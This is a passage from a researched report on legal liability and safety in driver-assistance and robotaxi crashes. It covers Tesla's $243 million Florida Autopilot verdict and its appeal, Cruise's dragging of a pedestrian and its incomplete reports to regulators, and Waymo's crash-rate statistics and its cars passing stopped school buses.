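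The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. It imposed them on Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, and in a case against a carmaker that evidence must show a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The award was therefore close to a criminal fine, although the jury did not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

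Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The limit in this case depends on whether the court multiplies the victims' whole loss or only Tesla's share of it.

| Basis for punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award, with no cap | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of 3 × $129 million = $387 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
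| Cap of 3 × $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Tesla's constitutional argument: no more than its compensatory damages | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.6 million |

Setting the cap as a multiple of Tesla's share of the loss reduces what Tesla owes by $72.3 million, while a multiple of the whole loss is too high to have any effect. Tesla also asked Bloom to cut its compensatory damages to $23 million, which would lower the cap to $69 million and the total to $92 million.

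Each percentage point of fault is worth $1.29 million in compensatory damages, and under the narrower reading it would also raise the cap on punitive damages by three times that amount. Oddly, a driver's recklessness would therefore reduce the punishment for a company's own conduct, even if that conduct was just as bad. But the narrower reading does keep the punishment in proportion to what the company has to pay the victims, which is presumably part of the purpose of a cap.

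### The appeal

Tesla could have settled for much less than the $243 million verdict, but it rejected a $60 million offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

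Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation.

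Business groups filed a brief the same day. NetChoice, one of the groups, argues that the jury judged a 2019 car by current standards. In another brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that a company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish if it followed industry standards. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems, but it died in committee in March.

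The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal than the finding that Tesla was liable. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, seek punitive damages. It found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Tesla says a federal court applying Florida law must follow that decision. Bloom declined to, because *Banner* was at an earlier stage and its record seemed to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The appeal may depend on how different the judges think the two records are. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

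### What the public loses when Tesla settles

Juries seldom hear such cases because courts often dismiss lawsuits over Tesla crashes or the company settles them (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, 71. She had got out of her vehicle on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, hit her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms.

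Settling has advantages for a victim's family. Angulo has waited more than seven years and could still lose on appeal. But the settlement means no jury will decide whether Full Self-Driving was defective in sun glare or how the fault should be divided. Other victims cannot learn what such a claim is worth, and later courts have no ruling to follow.

The Key Largo case shows how much evidence a lawsuit can make public if it isn't settled early. Bloom's order of June 2025, issued before the trial began, includes McGee's 23 lockouts, the German survey and Tesla's silence after the NTSB's recommendation. If Tesla had settled a few months earlier, much of this might not have become public.

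The public can learn about some safety failures without a lawsuit. Story's death led NHTSA to open an investigation, which it escalated in 2026 after finding crashes in which the system had not detected that glare, dust or fog was impairing its cameras. Bloomberg's reporters reconstructed her death partly from videos and photographs obtained through public-records requests. These sources can reveal that a system fails, but they are less likely to reveal what a company's staff knew about the failure and why they didn't fix it, which a jury needs to know before it awards punitive damages. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes agreements to conceal a public hazard unenforceable, but it does not require anyone to publish the evidence.

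### Does sharing the fault solve the problem?

Control over McGee's car was divided between him and Tesla. Only McGee could have prevented the crash in the last few seconds, but in the years before it, only Tesla could decide where Autopilot worked, how it checked on drivers and what happened after the twentieth lockout. The jury did not have to decide which of them was really in control, a question with no good answer. It could hold McGee mostly responsible and Tesla partly responsible, which is fairer than the result in Tempe, where one person took all the punishment.

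The case does not leave a responsibility gap either. McGee knew that he had to stop at the sign, and Tesla had good reason to know that drivers like him were not watching the road. As with the Patriot batteries, part of the trouble was that one party had the knowledge and another had immediate control. Tesla had the record of McGee's lapses, but McGee was the one at the brake pedal, and he was mistaken about what the car would do.

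The percentages are hard to defend because a driver's momentary lapse and a design decision that affects every car are different kinds of fault, and no formula converts them to a common scale. Another jury could have assigned Tesla 15% of the fault on the same evidence, making its compensatory damages $19.4 million, or 50%, making them $64.5 million.

Dividing fault between Tesla and the driver also protects bystanders better than drivers. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. The same defect could therefore cost Tesla $42.6 million in compensation if it killed a pedestrian and nothing if it killed the driver. Even a bystander may not receive full compensation if the driver cannot pay the larger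 share.

A company also has a financial reason to keep a human formally in charge. Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages if nobody had been in the driver's seat and the jury had put all the fault on the company. Because McGee was in the seat, Tesla's share was one-third of that, although the company had 23 recorded reasons to doubt that he was paying attention.

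## Cruise in San Francisco: a crash, a misleading report and a lost permit

In the Florida case, the driver, George McGee, bore two-thirds of the blame, but a driverless taxi has no driver to share it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

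Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had told the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, after blacking out parts of Exponent's.

### Hit twice at Market Street

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both moved off, and the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan, whose driver fled the scene, hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph, stopped with her underneath, and drove on after less than a tenth of a second.

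According to Exponent, the pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car could have avoided her only by braking at that instant. It braked half a second later and slowed by 0.5 mph before impact. A human driver would have done no better, because someone who needed 1.1 seconds to react would have travelled 9 metres at the car's speed before braking, and she was 6.5 metres away.

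Before the Nissan hit the woman, Cruise's software was tracking both and predicting paths consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what a collision between them might do. By a rough calculation, when the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car was 23 metres from where it later hit her and needed about 6.5 metres to stop. Exponent doubted that reacting to the Nissan's collision would have been enough to avoid hitting her, but its published calculation for that moment assumes human reaction times of two to three seconds.

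Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, examines what the Cruise car did before the crash. While the woman was crossing in front of it, the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of its way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and slowing would have given the car more time to react when she came back into its lane.

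### Why the car pulled over with her underneath

A driverless car that cannot safely continue driving needs to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which usually means being stopped out of traffic. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision.

The software used her last tracked position to calculate where the car had hit her. Just before the collision, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car still had no need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

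The car reached 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software misclassified this as a fault and stopped the car.

Cruise's software misjudged where the pedestrian was. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a trapped person's. Its label for her made no difference, unlike in Tempe, where Uber's software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg, because Cruise's software treated any unidentified object the car hit as a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

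Cruise also had remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car but does not drive it. The car contacted the assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for a reply. The dragging ended within about seven seconds, so no human had useful control of the car.

City officials had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may be why Cruise made them so quick to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape but dangerous if the car has misinterpreted the crash. Such an error is quite likely, because a collision can damage or block the sensors and the training data contains few examples of a person under a car. Koopman would not let a car move after an injury until a human had checked. This would block a lane for a few minutes, but it would protect a trapped person even if the software had not detected them.

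### What Cruise told people, and what it left out

Cruise issued a statement at 12:53 a.m. that described the Nissan's part in the crash but did not mention the dragging. The people who wrote it apparently did not know about the dragging yet, although *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the remote assistance contractors seemed to know almost immediately. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again, probably with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meeting with officials that morning.

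| Audience | What Cruise offered on 3 October | When they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the dragging, and a claim that the car stopped at once | 6 October, from a local politician |
| NHTSA | A video call that cut out, then the full video, then a written report without the dragging | After watching the full video |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video call; the two sides dispute what it showed | Later, from another agency |
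| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, played several times | During the meeting, by asking |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

The early news stories blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan, so Cruise's executives had a fair complaint. But Cruise staff told reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately", and kept saying so for hours after senior people in the communications team knew it was misleading. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

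Cruise planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. An engineer played it from home over a bad connection, and nobody described the car's second movement, which officials might have missed. Cruise did not consider the movement minor. Before the NHTSA call, a company lawyer called it the "biggest issue candidly". After the DMV call, the same lawyer wrote that "no regulator has really clued in", according to Luu's detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's findings.

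Cruise's omission of the dragging from its written report to NHTSA is harder to excuse, because a bad connection cannot explain it. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that cause injury or damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The report must include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's report, and a senior lawyer who did know approved it. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there was nothing to add. It included the dragging only in November, after General Motors pressed it to.

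California's rules required even less. Cruise read the DMV's crash form as applying to cars on a testing permit, but not to cars like this one that were already licensed to serve the public.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. It argued that a company planning a cover-up would probably not have sent NHTSA the full video the same day. That argument is reasonable, but Cruise and General Motors were paying the firm, and it did not interview any regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge and Quinn Emanuel's finding are in tension, but they do not directly contradict each other, because the charge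 concerned the written report and the finding rested mainly on the briefings.

### What it cost

| Date | Consequence | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | None | Dragging and incomplete account |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars | Not stated | Dragging |
| May 2024 | Press reported a settlement with the woman | $8–12 million | Her injuries |
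| June 2024 | Settlement with the CPUC | $112,500 | Incomplete account |
| September 2024 | NHTSA fine | $1.5 million | Incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine | $500,000 | False report |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis | More than $10 billion already spent | Cost and competition |

The fines total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise said or left out. The CPUC could have asked for much more. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million and reported that Cruise had offered $75,000. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the final amount of that fine. NHTSA's fine, covered in The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), came with an order to produce a plan for better reporting.

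The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company keeps to certain terms. Cruise had to run a safety compliance programme for three years and report on it annually. The reporting rule set out what Cruise's report had to contain, which is partly why federal prosecutors could charge the company over it, whereas Arizona's prosecutors never charged Uber over a death.

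Individuals lost their jobs but were not penalized in court. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Who was responsible for what

The Nissan's driver is mostly responsible for the first impact. The police judged that driver "most at fault", though they also cited the woman for crossing against the signal. The Cruise car's acceleration may have made its collision with her harder to avoid, but she would not have been lying in its lane if the Nissan had not hit her.

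The dragging is Cruise's responsibility alone. The Nissan's driver had no part in the decision to pull over, and there was no safety driver to serve as a moral crumple zone. The case also doesn't look much like a responsibility gap, because people at Cruise chose the rule that a car should move after a side impact. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", and Cruise's staff dismissed a regulator's question about predicting such collisions as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman counters that it is quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. How much blame anyone deserves depends on whether Cruise's engineers had considered a trapped pedestrian and accepted the risk or had never thought of it, which the published findings do not establish.

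Responsibility for the incomplete account is much easier to assign. The people who gave it knew the facts or could have asked a colleague who did, and they had full control over what they said.

### Which failure lost the permit?

The California DMV issued its order because, it said, Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover. The DMV wrote in the order that this omission "puts the safety of the public at risk".

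The safety reason could have been enough by itself, because the fault was real and was in the whole fleet. But there are signs that the omission mattered more. After a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine and collided with it in August 2023, the DMV limited the size of the fleet but did not suspend the permit. After the October crash, an official from the California Highway Patrol said the agencies felt they had been "punked". Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to being misled than to the crash.

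The omission also made it harder for Cruise to recover. Cruise soon had new software that would have kept the car still, but this could not restore the DMV's trust. It had not regained its driverless permits in California when General Motors gave up on robotaxis more than a year later. Cruise probably lost its permit because of the misleading account, but that does not fully explain the end of the business, since money and competition were by then also reasons to stop.

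### Consent depends on honest reports

Nobody asked San Francisco residents individually whether they would share their streets with driverless cars. The nearest thing to their consent is a permit, which publicly accountable officials grant on their behalf. This consent is imperfect because state agencies, not the city, issued the permits. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing driverless operations to expand.

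Consent also means little without information. A patient has not really agreed to an operation if the surgeon left out the main risk. Regulators similarly depend on the company for information, because it holds the video and the data. If it leaves out the worst part of one crash, they have reason to doubt its other reports too, including those that make its cars look safe.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record. The cars kept running in San Francisco with the same fault for three weeks. Regulators might have stopped them sooner if Cruise had given them a full account of the crash.

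This argument has limits. Even a fully candid report would have described a car driving off with a woman underneath it, and many people would have wanted the car off the road for that alone. The fines and the suspension also show how officials reacted, not how the public did.

### Can one terrible crash stop a good technology?

On the morning of the suspension, Vogt challenged the decision, asking the DMV's director whether it was right to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". A human driver had hit the woman first and then disappeared. Cruise has argued that driverless cars could greatly reduce the more than 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. If that is right, delaying them means more people die, but deaths in ordinary crashes don't attract the attention that this woman's injuries did. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage, the most it had received for any incident.

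The argument depends on a good overall record, and Cruise had driven too few miles to show one. The company said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the usual 95% confidence level, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million. Deaths are even rarer, and statisticians commonly count them per 100 million miles.

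A rare crash can also reveal a problem that is hidden in an average. Every car with the same software might have done what the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a person underneath, whereas one human driver panicking and driving off tells us little about other drivers. The DMV stopped only Cruise. Waymo's driverless taxis, which had a longer record, kept running in the same city.

The worry about vivid events is most convincing as advice to regulators. If they suspend a company as readily after an honest report as after a misleading one, its staff will learn to say as little as possible. Luu thinks Cruise was probably already more open than most big technology companies would have been. The DMV's response to the fire engine collision was a better model, because it reduced the risk and Cruise still had something to lose if it hid the next crash.

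## Waymo: a low crash rate and cars that pass stopped school buses

Cruise had driven too few miles to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven far more. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, and Waymo reports that they crashed much less often than human drivers. But during the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and kept doing so after the company said it had fixed the fault.

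### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate as high as r with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show that a fleet is less deadly than the average driver, but not by how much. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

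Waymo's total in June was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million, but the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In August 2026 an SUV driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet (9 metres) into the path of an empty Waymo car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo had detected him 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he struck its side. He died in hospital, and the police said nobody was at fault. The Waymo did much better than the Cruise car had in a similar position. His death still belongs in the count, because the human figures include crashes the driver did not cause. One death raises the mileage needed from about 3/r to 4.7/r, or 435 million miles.

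The answer also depends on which human rate is used for r. The national figure counts deaths, whereas a company's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, and a two-car crash that kills one person involves two vehicles. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding motorways. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, so 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. A fair comparison would probably require more miles, because the human total includes fast, deadly roads that Waymo's cars seldom used. Waymo says it has not driven enough to judge deaths separately.

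This assumes that the fleet stays the same. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo changes its software far more often than that. Strictly, the mile count would have to restart with each new version.

### Waymo's record and its human baseline

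Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with no such crashes could demonstrate a lower rate in less than a million miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million, which is 82% fewer, and they also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian where 93 were expected.

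The baseline comes from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, again without motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury figure because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

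Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* summarises their study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison of insurance claims, which does not rely on police reports. Teoh and colleagues, who had no such tie to Waymo, read reports of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one.

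| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer |

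The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Some of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the company also reports a larger reduction in San Francisco injury crashes, 90% compared with the 76% that Teoh and colleagues found. They found only a 35% reduction in reportable crashes of all kinds.

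Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones, 31 involved an empty car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured the effect across all the companies that report driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell just as much as injuries did. The fall in pedestrian injuries also does not depend on whether anyone was in the car.

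The companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang had a language model classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because it relied on the company's wording. Jang based the main result on the contact points instead.

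None of these problems looks big enough to cancel Waymo's advantage, though they make its size uncertain. It is also unclear whether the average human driver is the right comparison. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that crashes less often than humans do is not necessarily "safe". Nor is it settled how much safer than people the public wants such cars to be.

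### Would a careful driver have been doing 17 mph?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road between it and an SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

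Waymo said the car had slowed to about 6 mph when it hit the child, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The difference matters a lot to a child, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

But this comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same 17 mph, so it compares reactions and leaves out the choice of speed. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped it from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. If the car had been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared the same distance ahead, it would have stopped before reaching her.

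The same reasoning applies to the human driver in Waymo's model. Braking that only slows a car from 17 mph to 14 would bring a car going √(17² − 14²) = 9.6 mph to a full stop. A slower car also travels less distance before the driver reacts, so by a rough calculation, a person driving at about 13 mph who took a second to react and then braked hard would have stopped in time. The girl had nearly crossed in front of the Waymo when it hit her, so a slightly slower car might have missed her even without stopping.

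It is harder to say whether a careful person would have been going that slowly. The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was well within the law. But the limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going before that point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate inquiry, lists other reasons for caution. It was drop-off time, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with "appropriate caution".

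Many parents would have driven down that street at 20 mph, but a careful one who saw a line of cars letting out children might well have slowed to 10 or 12. The Waymo probably did better than an average driver, and better than an attentive driver at the same speed, but perhaps not as well as a careful driver who expected a child to run out. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which is closer to the careful driver's standard than to the average driver's. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

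### A remote worker answers "No"

Eleven days before the Santa Monica collision, another empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop signs were extended from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for those signals and wait.

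The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

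Remote assistance is meant to help a car in situations its software handles badly, and Waymo says an outside audit found that its programme met good industry practice. In Austin the assistance made things worse, because the car had correctly stopped for a school bus and a remote worker's wrong answer led it to drive on. This reversed the Patriot error, in which crews trusted a computer's wrong classification, because here the computer acted on a person's mistake.

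The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No", what the camera picture showed or how much time the worker had to look at it. If the picture clearly showed flashing lights and two stop signs, the worker was careless, but if it was blurred or left the signs out of frame, blaming the worker would make them a moral crumple zone.

Waymo's part is easier to judge, because one mistaken answer should not have been enough to send the car past the bus. A wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting for a minute or so, while a wrong "No" may send it past children who are crossing the road. Waymo could have required a second worker to confirm any "No", or kept the car still until its sensors showed that the bus's lights were off and its arms had folded back. Waymo chose the question, trained or approved the people who answered it, and decided how much their answers affected what the car did.

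If the car had hit a child, her family could have sued the remote worker's employer over the wrong answer or the system's producer over a defect. If one company is both employer and producer, the family can bring both claims against it and needs only one to succeed. If a contractor employs the remote workers, each company has a reason to blame the other, and the family may have to establish what went wrong in a split-second exchange between the car's computer in Texas and a worker in Michigan.

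### The recall and the incidents after it

By January Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, for a different mistake from the one in Michigan. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filled in, attributes the mistake to software released in August 2025 that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

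| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | First known incident of this kind |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a news report |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in every affected car |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
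| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA opened its inquiry after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along its other side past the stop sign. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened, given how far the fleet drove each week.

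Waymo owns all its cars and had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing changed nothing on the road. The recall's value is legal, because it puts the defect and its cause on the public record and lets NHTSA check later whether the remedy was adequate.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lawyers for Austin's school district wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured them on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. One car had driven past a bus just after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects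 office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to stop, saying its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin had counted 24 by mid-January.

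Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, doubts that the recall identified the whole fault. Waymo described cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off too early, but Koopman says many of the videos show cars that did not visibly slow. The Oltorf Street incident was a third kind of case, because a person released that car. If the violations had several causes, a fix could work as Waymo intended and still leave many of them.

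In November 2026 NHTSA opened its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and it appears to have produced no result by early December.

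Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. It could be true despite the later incidents if most of them happened over the winter. A lack of citations since March also suggests that the cars improved. In autumn 2025, they were committing 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone. At that rate, Austin would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays.

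Still, a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, especially where buses have no cameras. Austin had counted 19 of its 24 violations by 20 November 2025, so if most of NHTSA's incidents came after the fix, many must have happened elsewhere or after mid-January. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an anonymous blog post that goes through the filing, notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Without that total, outsiders cannot work out how often the cars still fail.

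### Who gets the ticket?

Traffic law was written for vehicles with human drivers. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and let it go, because there was no driver to ticket. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can instead give the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the DMV. Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purpose of judging whether the vehicle broke traffic rules. Britain plans to make a named company responsible for how each self-driving car drives.

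Austin's simpler solution was to ticket Waymo, which owns every car in its fleet. Cameras on the school district's buses record the vehicles that pass them. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, puts the tickets at $300 each, so 24 would come to $7,200.

A $300 fine is enough for most people to notice, but it is trivial for a company the size of Waymo. A human driver who keeps offending can eventually lose their licence, whereas Waymo has no single licence to take away, because the same software drives thousands of cars in several cities. The company would have more reason to act if fines rose steeply with each repeat offence, or if regulators could suspend its driving near schools until it proved that a fix worked. California's DMV did something similar when it halved Cruise's fleet after the collision with a fire engine.

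### Does a better average excuse a known fault?

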